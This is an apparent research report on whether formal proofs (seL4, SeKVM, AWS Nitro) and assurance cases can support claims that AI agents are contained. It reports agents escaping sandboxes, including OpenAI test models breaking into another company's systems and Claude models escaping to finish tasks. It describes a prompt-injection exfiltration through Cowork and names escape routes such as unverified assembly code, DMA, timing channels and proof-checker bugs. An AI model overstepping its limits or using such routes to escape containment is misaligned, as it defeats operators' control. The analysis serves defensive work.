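# How far formal verification and assurance cases can support claims that an AI agent is contained

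## What it means to claim that an AI agent is contained

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it run commands, edit files and fetch things over a network. Developers use agents to write code, and laboratories give new models the same kind of access to find out what they can do, including whether they can break into computers. When the people running an agent say that it is contained, as they often do, they mean that it cannot cause certain effects outside some boundary, even if it tries. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes containment, which limits what an agent can do, from supervision, which means watching what it does. How far such claims can be trusted became a pressing question in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test got around the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into another company's systems (OpenAI, *The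 Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

### The confinement problem

The problem is much older than AI agents. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, described a customer who runs someone else's program, such as one that calculates taxes, and has to give it private data. The program can harm the customer by doing the job badly, in which case the wrong answers are at least evidence for a complaint. It can also pass the data to its owner, usually without leaving any sign. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the "confinement problem". Confinement in this sense requires only that the program not leak data. It doesn't guarantee that the program will still work, and the program may well crash when it tries to get out.

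Lampson's list of possible leaks starts with crude ones. The program can remember the data until its owner next calls it, write a file where the owner will look, or send the owner a message. Then the list gets stranger. The program can encode data in the bill it sends for its services, or work the machine harder and then less hard, so that another program can read a signal from the changing speed of the system. Lampson sorted these paths into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended for passing information at all. (A covert channel has a sender who uses it on purpose. Engineers speak of a side channel when a system gives information away without that, for instance through how long an operation takes.)

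Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would stop every leak. Lampson called this total isolation and thought it quite impractical, since even an ordinary request to the operating system is a call. A weaker rule requires any program the confined one calls to be confined too, unless the customer trusts it. The operating system's supervisor cannot be confined, so it has to be trusted. A trustworthy supervisor must block every channel, and Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify them all in a system of even moderate complexity. For legitimate and covert channels, he proposed letting the customer dictate what goes into them. Where that is impractical, one can accept some leakage and limit its rate.

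Nearly all of this carries over to AI agents. But Lampson started by assuming that engineers already knew well enough how to stop a program from reading or changing data without permission, and that assumption has aged less well. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) point to Copy Fail, a recently disclosed flaw that let programs raise their own privileges on Linux and had been in the system for nearly ten years.

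### The layers around an agent

The modern counterpart of Lampson's supervisor is the kernel, the core of an operating system. The kernel controls memory, processes and access to hardware. A program must go through the kernel to open a file or a network connection.

A container is a package of software that runs with its own restricted view of the machine. NIST (2017), the US standards agency, defines containers as "a form of operating system virtualization combined with application software packaging". A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, including its own kernel. A hypervisor is the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer and keeps them apart. Docker's *Isolation layers*, documentation for a product that runs coding agents, explains that containers share the kernel of the host (the computer they run on), while each of the product's agents gets a microVM, a small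 virtual machine with a separate Linux kernel. A flaw in the host's kernel may therefore be enough for an agent to escape a container. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, argues that an agent in a microVM would first have to break through the software that runs the virtual machine, but adds that security also depends on how well the system is built.

The sandbox is the restricted computing environment in which an agent's commands run. It can be a container, a virtual machine or an ordinary process under strict rules. The word is also used for things that don't keep a hostile program away from a real network. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) warns that in writing about agents it can mean an environment that a language model imitates, and Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, find researchers using it for simulators and supervised field trials.

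The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must work correctly for a security property to hold. NIST defines it as the "totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", covering hardware, firmware and software. For an agent in a virtual machine, it includes the processor, the hypervisor and whatever filters network traffic. Egress is network traffic that leaves the sandbox, either directly or through another service that relays it.

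### Where the model runs

The AI model usually runs outside the sandbox, on a separate server, and produces text. A program called the harness extracts actions from that text, has them carried out and returns the results to the model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the model and harness the "brain" and the sandbox and tools the "hands". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the same division in Inspect, its software for testing models. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, as AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains.

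There are therefore two boundaries, and the first surrounds the place where the commands run. The second surrounds the model's server and often the harness too, along with the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and any passwords the harness holds. Evidence about one boundary is not evidence about the other, so anyone who claims containment has to say which one they mean.

In Inspect, a single setting cuts a container off from the network, but AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of the Inspect manual, warns that the setting applies only to processes inside the container. A web search tool runs outside it, so an agent with that tool can still send queries to the web even though its sandbox has no network access.

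The boundary can change during a product's life, as it did for Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work. At first the whole agent program ran inside a virtual machine. Cowork was unusable when the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the program out and left only code execution inside. Anthropic judged the effect on security to be minimal because the virtual machine still restricts the files and network that the code can reach. That judgment may be right, but a claim about what the virtual machine contains no longer covers the agent program.

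### The parts of a containment claim

A containment claim is a statement that an agent, in a named configuration, cannot cause named effects outside a named boundary, under stated assumptions. Whoever makes the claim has to specify the agent, its configuration, the boundary, the forbidden effects, the permitted channels, the abilities the agent may have, and the period the claim covers. Saying only that "the agent is sandboxed" leaves almost all of these unspecified.

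The claim that an AI agent is contained does not specify which agent. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, and that more capable models are better at finding routes nobody thought to forbid. Tests of last year's model may therefore be weak evidence about this year's. The number of agents also matters, because two agents that should be working separately may find a way to communicate.

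One line of configuration can determine whether a sandbox built by Inspect has internet access. When Inspect writes the settings for a container itself, it switches the network off. If a user supplies a settings file, that file replaces Inspect's, and unless it includes the same line, the container gets outbound internet access by default.

Choosing between the commands and the model does not fully specify the boundary. Prasakis divides the edge of a sandbox in two. The "south" boundary faces the host and protects its files and programs. The "north" boundary faces every other machine and protects both the data in the sandbox and the outside world. A virtual machine with a sound hypervisor and an open internet connection is well protected at the south boundary but has no protection at the north.

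The forbidden effects are violations of integrity or confidentiality. Integrity means that a program cannot change what it has no authority to change, and confidentiality means that information does not reach a party not authorised to have it. An agent that deletes a company's database violates integrity, and one that posts the company's source code on a public site violates confidentiality. Containment needs both properties, partly because each protects the other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, about its coding agent, explains that without limits on the network, a compromised agent could send out keys that give access to other computers, and that without limits on files, it could easily escape the sandbox and then reach the network. Neither property covers whether the agent tells the truth. Moon and Varshney say their method cannot enforce truthfulness or rule out deception, since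 these depend on what the words mean.

When people claim that an agent is contained, they most often forget the permitted channels. An agent with no way to communicate is useless, so every working sandbox has some openings. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that an unfiltered channel, or a helper tool running outside the sandbox, means protection is no longer complete. A filtered channel can also fail. Cowork's network filter had to allow traffic to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to run. An outside party then showed that instructions hidden in a user's file could get the agent to upload other files to an attacker's account on that service. The filter checked where the traffic was going but not whose account it was for. Anthropic wrote that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated". The company now treats each approved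 address as a grant of everything one can do at that address, which is a much better way to state the claim.

Information also comes in through such openings. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment in which the institute put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox and told it to find out where it was. At first, the sandbox's only outside links were relays to language models. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred the full name of the employee running it, and pieced together a history of the institute's research from a list of over a thousand model names that one request returned. Learning these things is not an escape, but it shows that a link can carry a lot of information its designers never considered.

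The strength of a containment claim also depends on what it assumes the agent can do. A claim that holds only while the agent lacks administrator rights is far weaker than one that holds regardless, and AISI's manual warns that a capable model may get those rights inside its container. Prasakis makes the safer assumption that the agent is hostile and has full privileges inside the sandbox, whether it became hostile because somebody planted instructions in a web page or because the model itself went wrong.

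Finally, a containment claim should state the period it covers, because the software and the services an agent talks to change. Leaks can also be delayed. In Lampson's first example, a program stores data until its owner calls it. Similarly, a sandbox that keeps its files between tasks can leak data from one task during a later one.

### A coding agent and its claim

The running example is a company that uses a coding agent to fix bugs in a private software project. The agent's harness and all its commands run in a virtual machine on the company's server. The machine has no direct internet access, but it can connect to an internal package server for the ready-made software that most programs need, and to a relay that carries text to the model and back. OpenAI used a similar design before the July incident. It disabled the internet for some tasks but gave its sandboxes access to a package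 server that it hosted itself.

The full containment claim might read:

> This version of the model and harness, in this virtual machine with these settings, cannot change any file, program or setting outside the machine, and cannot pass the project's code, data or passwords to anyone outside it, including other agents. The claim covers one task, from the start of a freshly built virtual machine until its deletion when the task ends. The two exceptions are that the agent may download approved packages from the package server and may exchange text with its model through the relay. The claim holds even if the agent controls everything inside the virtual machine and is trying to get out. It assumes that the processor, the hypervisor, the host's kernel and the network filter work as specified, that the package server stores nothing the agent writes and forwards nothing on its behalf, and that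 the relay connects only to the model. It does not cover signals sent through timing or machine load, the security of the model's own server, or what happens when someone later runs the agent's code.

This is longer than "the agent is sandboxed", but a person could check or dispute each sentence. It is also less reassuring. The project's code leaves the virtual machine, because the model has to read it. The package server is now part of the trusted computing base, though its makers may never have thought of it as a security device. Even an ordinary download request reveals which package the agent asked for, and on a strict reading of Lampson, that information would need a limit too.

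### Tests, proofs and assurance cases

One way to check whether an agent is contained is to run the system and record what happens. If the company has a thousand agents try to get out and none succeeds, it has learned that those attempts failed, but not whether a different attempt would succeed.

Formal verification covers those as well, within limits. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement of the required behaviour, and proves that a mathematical model of the system meets it in every case the model covers. A computer checks each step of the proof. For the network filter, the proof might show that messages can go only to the package server and the relay. Moon and Varshney rank such a universal guarantee above any finite set of tests, and they prove one for a small agent framework, the software that turns an AI model's requests into actions. Their proof allows for any action the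 AI could choose, but it doesn't cover faults in the underlying operating system, sandbox or hardware.

Interest in such proofs goes beyond academic computer science. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked formal verification of security properties ninth among the ten most important priorities in AI security. They did not include it among the ten most cost-effective. The paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded a company whose products closely fit this priority, but the experts set the ranking.

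An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. It combines the proof about the filter with the tests of the package server and the assumptions about the processor, and it should clearly state the residual risk that remains after all of these. Singh and colleagues propose that the claim is only as strong as the weakest piece of evidence it needs. If the company has proved its network filter correct but has never examined the package server, its claim about the coding agent is only as strong as its unexamined assumption that the server is secure.

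## What the seL4 kernel proofs establish and what they assume

seL4 is a small operating system kernel with an unusually complete set of published proofs. It is a microkernel, which means that it does only the jobs that need full control of the hardware, such as dividing up memory and passing messages. File systems, networking and device drivers run on top of it as ordinary programs. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts it at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, against tens of millions for a mainstream operating system. Heiser is one of its creators.

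If the company in the running example ran its coding agent on seL4, the kernel would be the layer between the agent's virtual machine and everything else on the server. The proofs would support many claims about the kernel, but they would not establish that the agent is contained.

### From specification to code

The seL4 team finished its first proof in July 2009. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the kernel at three levels of detail. The abstract specification defines what each request to the kernel does. The executable specification adds how the kernel does it, including data structures, search orders and size limits. The C code is the third and most detailed level.

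Refinement links the levels. A lower level refines a higher one if the higher one allows everything the lower one can do. For example, a program may ask the kernel to change the priority of a thread (a single line of execution within a program). The abstract specification has no rule about priorities and only requires the kernel to run some ready thread or else idle. In the executable specification, threads wait in queues, one for each priority, and the kernel searches from the highest-priority queue down. If the thread is in a queue, the C code takes it out, puts it in the queue for its new priority if it is ready to run, and then records the new priority.

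To prove refinement, the team showed that each step of the code has a matching step in the specification. Let s be a state of the code, σ a state of the specification, and R a relation that holds when the two describe the same situation. Then:

> If R(σ, s) holds and the code can go from s to s′, the specification can go from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds.

The queues duplicate information in the threads' own records, so Klein and colleagues had to prove that the two always agree. If a programmer updated one and forgot the other, the proof would fail there. The team proved that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

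The most useful feature of the proof for AI agents is that it allows programs running on the kernel to do anything with the memory and registers they can reach. It therefore covers honest, faulty and malicious programs, and does not depend on how clever the agent is. As long as the assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, never loops forever, and never behaves unexpectedly because of a malformed request.

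A specification can contain mistakes too. Klein and colleagues accept that a cynic could fairly say the proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification, but they point out that the specification is a third of the size of the code and much easier to reason about.

Around 2013 the group extended the chain of proofs below C, using tools that check whether the compiled machine code behaves as the C code specifies. Where this check applies, nobody has to trust the compiler, which is hundreds of thousands of lines long.

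The 2009 proof took about 20 person-years, 11 of them specific to seL4 and the rest for reusable tools and research. The proof was 200,000 lines long, while the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and had taken 2.2 person-years to design and write. The work uncovered 144 bugs in the C code, after student projects and a port to another processor had found 16. Many were simple typos, but these were often serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole. One later feature changed less than 5% of the code and took about a person-year to re-verify, so an update can easily leave a user with a kernel that the old proof doesn't cover.

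Heiser reports that the proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. The labour that earlier proofs required is probably a poor guide to what future ones will need, though. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

### The integrity and information-flow theorems

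Code can match a specification that lets any program read everything, so the group proved separate theorems about security. These theorems rely on capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each grant particular rights to a particular object, such as a page of memory or a message channel. A program cannot access an object without the appropriate capability.

The integrity theorem dates from 2011. In simplified notation, let p be the program that is running, and let the system go from state s to state t. Then for every object x:

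> If x differs between s and t, then p has authority to change x.

Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, added the theorem about confidentiality, for 8,830 lines of C. It concerns partitions, which are groups of programs that the security policy treats as one. Let p be any partition and c the one now running. Take two possible states of the system, s₁ and s₂, and let each move on by one step, to t₁ and t₂. Write s₁ ~p s₂ if p cannot tell the two states apart, and c ⇝ p if the policy lets information flow from c to p. The theorem is then:

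> If s₁ ~p s₂ and s₁ ~scheduler s₂, and if c ⇝ p implies s₁ ~c s₂, then t₁ ~p t₂.

If the two states look the same to partition p before the step, they also look the same to it afterwards, unless the running partition had permission to pass it information. The scheduler condition ensures that the same partition is running in both cases. No partition may influence the schedule, because any partition could then use it to pass information to any other. Partitions may detect that others have run, but not what they did.

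This is a version of intransitive noninterference, which means that permissions don't add up along a chain. If the policy lets an internet-facing partition send data to a malware filter, and lets the filter send data to a partition for office work, the internet-facing partition still has no permission to send data directly to the office partition. The theorem doesn't cover whether the filter catches any malware.

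Confidentiality was harder to prove than integrity, partly because refinement doesn't automatically preserve it. For example, a specification might let the kernel set a public bit to either 0 or 1, and the code might set it to a copy of a secret bit. The code would satisfy the specification but leak the secret every time. Murray and colleagues therefore had to remove such choices from the specification wherever a program could see the result. Their proof took about two and a half people 21 months, while the integrity proof took a team of that size four months.

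The 2013 theorem also applies only to systems that turn off direct memory access by devices, deliver no device interrupts, and never change the channels between partitions. Until June 2026, the timetable had to stay fixed for as long as the system ran. That month Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, announced a proved version that can load different timetables for different phases.

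### Two partitions on one server

Suppose the company divides its server into two partitions. One runs the agent's virtual machine. The other is a gateway that holds the network rules and the package server's password, and it alone controls the network card. The agent's only capabilities are to read and write its own memory, write to a request buffer and read from a reply buffer. The gateway can read the requests and write the replies. The policy therefore contains both agent ⇝ gateway and gateway ⇝ agent.

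The integrity theorem implies that the agent cannot change the network rules, alter the gateway's program or operate the network card. Sending the kernel a strange request won't help, because functional correctness covers every possible request. The agent also cannot read the password from the gateway's memory. While the agent is running, c is the agent, and its own steps cannot show it anything that depends on what it couldn't already see.

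A bug in the gateway could still leak the password to the agent. The policy lets information flow from the gateway to the agent, so the theorem doesn't limit what the gateway writes in the reply buffer. The agent is also allowed to write the project's entire source code into the request buffer, and if the gateway then forwards the code to a stranger, the kernel has still met its specification. The Cowork leak, in which files went to an attacker's account at an approved address, could have happened on top of seL4 without violating either theorem.

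If the company removed the request buffer and the permission that goes with it, the agent could no longer affect the gateway, at least through the memory, registers and other storage that the proof models. But the agent could also no longer request packages.

### Which versions have which proofs

The theorems apply only to particular builds of the kernel on particular processors. The table combines seL4's official list, *Verified Configurations*, with two proofs that Proofcraft completed in June and August 2026.

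| Build of seL4 | C code matches specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Proof covers hypervisor mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | No |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | No |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | No |
| Real-time version, 64-bit RISC-V | Yes, since June 2026 | No | No |

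The list does not count the "fast path", an optimised route for common messages, as verified on x86 or RISC-V. *The seL4 verification project*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group that created the kernel, reports proofs of correct compilation to binary code on 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V, but the list mentions this property only for one 32-bit Arm board. Neither source mentions it for 64-bit Arm, so the compiler there remains part of the trusted computing base.

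No proof covers a kernel running on several processor cores at once. Proofcraft is extending the proofs to a design that runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core. It is also porting the proof of the real-time version, which gives tasks guaranteed shares of processor time, to 64-bit Arm. Heiser expects the verification of that version to finish in 2027.

If the company's server has an ordinary x86 processor, the company must rely on seL4's x86 proof, which covers neither security theorem and leaves out hypervisor mode, which the company needs to run the agent's virtual machine. In November 2025 the developers fixed a bug in this unverified virtual machine support that could crash the kernel and dated back to version 4.0.0 (seL4 release notes, 2025). In July 2026 they fixed a worse bug, which let a virtual machine run its own code inside the kernel if the program managing that virtual machine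 cooperated (seL4 release notes for version 16.0.0, 2026). The company could therefore truthfully say that its agent ran on seL4 even though the proofs did not apply to the barrier the agent faced.

A single core of a 64-bit Arm machine would be a much better match. There, each virtual machine has its own copy of the program that imitates hardware, and that copy runs outside the kernel. If the agent took over its copy, the kernel would still confine the agent.

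### The assumptions, one by one

Even a build with every proof rests on a list of assumptions, which the project publishes as seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*.

The proofs assume that the kernel's assembly code is correct. On Arm this is about 340 lines, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and for handling hardware. In the example, this code saves and restores the processor's registers when the server switches between the agent and the gateway, and a mistake could let one partition disturb or see the other's values. The July 2026 release fixed a mistake of this kind, which the developers rated as medium severity. On Arm systems in hypervisor mode, including verified ones, the kernel had failed to protect one register properly when switching, so one virtual machine could sometimes overwrite another's value.

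The proofs don't cover the kernel's boot code, which is about 1,200 lines long. They begin only once the kernel is in memory and in a consistent initial state. If the boot code laid out memory incorrectly, the agent's memory and the gateway's might overlap from the start, and the theorems would not rule this out. Giving each partition the right capabilities is a separate, later step, which has its own proofs on some platforms.

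The proofs also assume that the hardware behaves as the formal model predicts. Heiser notes that Arm and RISC-V now have formal descriptions of their instructions, but that nothing guarantees a given chip follows them. Some memory chips can change stored values when a program accesses them too intensively. An agent that can run arbitrary code is well placed to find such faults. The company's claim openly assumes that the processor works as specified, but this assumption is not evidence that it does.

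The proofs also assume that the kernel correctly manages two kinds of fast temporary storage. Caches hold copies of recently used memory, and the translation lookaside buffer (TLB) holds recent translations from a program's addresses to physical ones. If an old translation remained after the kernel had taken a page of memory away from the agent, the agent might still reach that page. In 2009 the team relied on ordinary testing to check this management. The July 2026 release fixed a critical flaw in cache maintenance that could crash some 32-bit Arm systems, including verified builds. In the example, such a crash would have stopped the company's server without letting the agent out, and the agent lacks the capabilities needed to trigger it.

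Virtual memory is the hardware mechanism that prevents programs from accessing the kernel's memory or each other's. The project has fully verified this protection. The assurance is weaker for the kernel's own use of memory. The proof assumes that memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel runs. The team justified this assumption by proving conditions that it had worked out by hand. "You have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions," the project writes. The company can do little about this assumption except rely on the experts.

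The assumption about direct memory access (DMA) would probably cause the company the most trouble. Many devices use DMA to write to memory without going through the processor, and the proofs assume that such devices are absent or behave correctly. The gateway's network card almost certainly uses DMA, so a faulty driver could make the card overwrite the kernel. The project says that drivers for these devices "can and must be formally verified" for the proof to carry over. Engineers usually add an IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which memory a device can reach. Heiser relies on one to confine untrusted drivers in LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4. This is a sensible precaution, but it is unproven because none of the verified configurations covers an IOMMU.

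The last assumption, which concerns only confidentiality, is that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can travel. The project acknowledges that this is false. The proof covers storage inside the kernel but not timing. Murray and colleagues give the example of a kernel request that delays the switch to the next partition. They also mention caches and processor temperature, as well as undocumented hardware features that the kernel never reads. The company's claim excludes signals sent through timing or machine load, so it is consistent with the theorem on those channels, but it would need another exception for undocumented hardware features.

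### Trusting the proof checker

Trusting the seL4 proofs requires trusting the program that checked them, which for most of the proofs is Isabelle/HOL. Only a small core of that program can create theorems, so a bug elsewhere should make a proof fail rather than let a false one through. For the step from C to binary code, the group also used automated tools that, by its own account, offer less assurance. Murray and colleagues called faulty reasoning in machine-checked proofs "a non-issue in practice", and the project advises anyone worried about the proofs to worry about the assumptions above instead.

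The seL4 proofs rely on the proof checker Isabelle, and a recent failure in another widely used checker, Lean, slightly weakens the case for trusting such tools. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. The disproof was false and exploited a bug in Lean's core. An independent checker called nanoda had also accepted it. Paulson, who created Isabelle, writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that people have found such bugs in Isabelle as well. He knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that the main one had missed.

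Lean's creator is more optimistic about independent checkers. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that fooling both programs took two unrelated bugs, and that nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs in a newer version. By October, Lean came with four additional checkers. Under close human supervision, Claude wrote one of them and proved it consistent, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). Lean's official core checked that proof, so the verification is still partly circular.

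An unknown bug in Isabelle, the proof checker, seems a small worry for the existing seL4 proofs. People wrote them mostly by hand, over many years, while trying to understand the kernel, so it is unlikely that they made a mistake that such a bug happened to let through. The danger is greater when an AI system writes a proof with the sole aim of getting the checker to accept it, because the system could succeed by exploiting a bug in the checker.

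### Where an attacker would look

The seL4 project says its assumptions "are not limitations or problems". The proofs let someone who wants to trust the kernel concentrate on a few small, specific pieces instead of examining many thousands of lines of code. The project also reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code, about 10,000 lines, since 2009. In the same period, the developers found small defects in every class of unverified code, even within verified configurations.

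The list of assumptions behind the proofs is public, and an attacker who reads it has no reason to attack the proved C code. A capable agent could instead attack the assembly code, the caches or the network card. The clean record of the verified code is not evidence of how hard those are to break.

The same list of assumptions shows both attackers and defenders where to look for flaws, and the defenders have started to use it. For version 17.0.0, released later in 2026, the developers audited code outside the scope of the proofs, and the seL4 project thanked Anthropic for reporting a number of the problems they fixed. They are in a much better position than the defenders of Linux, for which Heiser counts about ten critical exploits a year and where the next flaw could be almost anywhere in the system. But the list helps the company only if somebody checks the assumptions against the company's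 own processor, devices and build. The list also stops at the edge of the kernel, so it leaves out the gateway's program and the package server, and every download the agent requests passes through both.

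## What has been proved about hypervisors in use

A company that needs a virtual machine for its coding agent is more likely to rent one from a cloud provider than to build a server around seL4. The provider's hypervisor then isolates the agent from other customers on the same computer. In June 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) began renting out servers on which the part of the hypervisor that enforces this isolation has machine-checked proofs. But AWS wrote those proofs to protect its customers' data, and they support only part of what a company renting the server wants to claim about its agent.

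### Two translations for every address

The processor normally translates the addresses a program uses into real memory addresses. It does this with a page table, kept by the kernel, that lists where each page (a fixed-size block) of the program's data is stored. In a virtual machine, the addresses in the kernel's page table must themselves be translated into real ones. The hypervisor keeps a second table for each virtual machine for this purpose, so the processor translates every address twice. On Arm processors, the second step is called stage two translation.

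Suppose a program in the agent's virtual machine reads from page 5. The guest kernel (the one inside the virtual machine) has a table that sends page 5 to page 9, and the hypervisor's table sends page 9 to page 4,012 of the real memory. Write G for the guest's table and S for the hypervisor's. An access to address a then lands on:

> S(G(a))

An agent that has taken over the guest kernel can make any change to G, but it can still reach only the real pages listed in S. Two virtual machines therefore have separate memory if their S tables have no real page in common. Neither can change its own S if no guest's S lists the pages that store these tables. The hypervisor has to preserve both conditions every time it changes a table. It also has to wipe a page before giving it to another guest, and protect the values each guest leaves in the processor's registers.

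This is harder on a machine with several processor cores. *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a faulty function that writes a wrong entry into S and immediately replaces it with the right one. The function holds a lock while it does this, so no other part of the hypervisor touches the half-finished table. But the translation hardware ignores such locks, so a guest running on another core could use the wrong entry before it is replaced and read someone else's secrets. Earlier proof methods would have treated the faulty function as equivalent to a correct one, because both produce the same final table. Li and colleagues devised a stricter form of refinement that keeps such intermediate steps visible.

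### A small core under a large hypervisor

Li and colleagues estimate that KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, has more than two million lines of code, counting Linux itself. At the rate of the seL4 proof, verifying KVM would take over 2,000 person-years. Its programmers also did not write it with proofs in mind.

Verifiers get around this by moving the S tables, and everything else that gives access to a guest's data, into a small core with more privilege than the rest of the hypervisor. The rest must send the core a request for anything it needs done to a guest, and the core checks each request. The proof holds however the rest behaves, so nobody has to verify the rest. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* traces the idea to John Rushby's "separation kernel" of 1981, which enforces isolation between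 compartments and leaves other software to decide what goes in them.

Li and colleagues restructured KVM in this way and called the result SeKVM. Its core has 3,800 lines, 400 of them in assembly language, and the proofs cover the assembly too, unlike seL4's. Everything else, including the host's whole Linux kernel, went into an untrusted part called KServ. The team used the proof checker Coq and needed two person-years. They proved that the core protects the confidentiality and integrity of each virtual machine's data even if an attacker controls KServ and all the other virtual machines. The attacker they assume can also try to write directly to memory through devices, which SeKVM blocks with an IOMMU.

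Most of the bugs in the restructured code turned up during the noninterference proofs, which showed that the specification itself was insecure. Proving that the core met its specification did not reveal these bugs.

Strict noninterference would also have ruled out ordinary use. When a guest sends encrypted data through a network device run by KServ, it changes what KServ sees, which counts as an information flow. In the proof, the team therefore replaced deliberately released data with numbers that don't depend on the sender. Any remaining flow is unintended, and the theorem excludes it. This is sensible when the sender is a customer, but it is a problem when the sender is the one to be contained, because the theorem doesn't exclude data released on purpose.

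### The Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS built its core from scratch. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) announced it to other researchers in December 2025. The core is a small program, written in Rust, that sits beneath the Nitro Hypervisor and controls the stage two tables. The Nitro Hypervisor, which has run AWS's virtual machines since 2017, still creates and schedules them, moves them between servers and decides how much memory they get. But it can no longer access their data directly and has to make a hypercall, a request to the software below it.

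The engine became generally available in June 2026 and is always on for machines that use Graviton5, AWS's newest Arm processor. According to InfoQ (2026), this made AWS the first major public cloud to run formally verified isolation between virtual machines in production. *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (Saidi, 2026) calls Nitro "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor", which is a slight overstatement. AWS has verified much of the engine, but not the larger Nitro Hypervisor that runs on top of it, because the design is meant to make verifying that hypervisor unnecessary.

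The AWS team wrote the engine in a restricted subset of Rust, which they call μRust, and defined the meaning of that subset inside Isabelle/HOL, the checker behind most of the seL4 proofs. For each piece of code c they wrote a contract. The contract consists of a precondition P, which must hold before the code runs, and a postcondition Q, which must hold afterwards. They then worked backwards from Q to the weakest precondition, wp(c, Q), which is the least demanding condition that guarantees Q. For an addition x + y, for example, it requires that the sum not be too large for the computer to store. What remains to prove is:

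> P implies wp(c, Q)

The contracts also require the code to finish and to run without memory errors or crashes. One contract covers a virtual processor that tries to switch itself on. It must already be on to make the request, so the engine has to return the error "already on" and leave everything else in the system unchanged. Amazon Science describes the formal version of this simple rule as complex, because it has to account for all the checks that come before the error is returned.

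These contracts give functional correctness. The integrity result, in simplified notation, concerns an operation on virtual machine w that takes the system from state s to state t:

> If v is a different virtual machine from w, then v's private state is the same in s and t.

The confidentiality result, like seL4's, is a form of noninterference, which means that a guest's private data does not affect what an observer sees, except through information that the guest may release.

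Mulligan put the models and proofs at about 260,000 lines in December 2025, and by mid-2026 they had grown to 330,000. Amazon Science calls this comparable in scale to seL4, which is true of the seL4 proof as first published but not of today's much longer one. Amazon's article on the proof checker, *Isabelle/HOL*, reports that an ordinary laptop could check the quarter-million-line version in half an hour. It adds that much of that length is specifications, which describe the processor, the hypercalls and the security properties. A checker cannot tell whether these descriptions are correct, so AWS generated runnable code from its specifications and used it in conformance tests, which compare a system's behaviour with its specification.

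### What the Nitro proofs leave out

The proofs don't yet cover everything the engine does, although Mulligan wrote that it behaves as specified "for all operations". In a 2026 conference talk on the project, Chong, Dockins and colleagues list what the proofs cover: the core hypercalls for managing virtual machines, guest power management, various utility calls, and some of the handling of aborts, which occur when a memory access fails. Saidi describes the covered hypercalls as those for bringing up, running and tearing down a virtual machine.

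The parts not yet verified include the management of PCI devices and the handling of virtual interrupts. PCI is the standard way to attach hardware such as network cards. An interrupt is a signal that makes a processor stop and deal with something, and the hypervisor has to imitate such signals for its guests. A guest needs both for almost anything useful, so an agent would have many opportunities to run code that the proofs don't cover. AWS tests that code, and Rust prevents many common memory errors, so it may well be sound.

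The proofs also assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct, and Saidi refers readers to an AWS white paper for the details. Some builds of seL4 depend less on the compiler being correct, because a further check covers the compiled code.

Mulligan's team separately verified the locks that coordinate the processor cores, using two other tools, Iris and Verus. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) also lists key components of the engine among the code Amazon has verified with Verus. These proofs matter a great deal because Graviton5 has 192 cores. Amazon Science has promised a later account of the project's reasoning about concurrent code. Until it appears, outsiders can't easily judge how well the results from different tools fit together.

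To limit signals through shared hardware, AWS relies on a design rule that the theorems don't cover. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* explains that different customers' virtual machines never share a processor core's threads or its nearest caches, which removes the channels that depend on sharing those parts.

Anyone who doubts a machine-checked proof can normally run the checker on it. AWS has published its general proof tools as a library called AutoCorrode, and a 2026 tutorial at PLDI, a programming languages conference, used exercises from the project. But in June 2026 Saidi wrote that AWS still planned to make the engine's own code and proofs available to third parties for inspection, and no outside review of them appears to have been published since.

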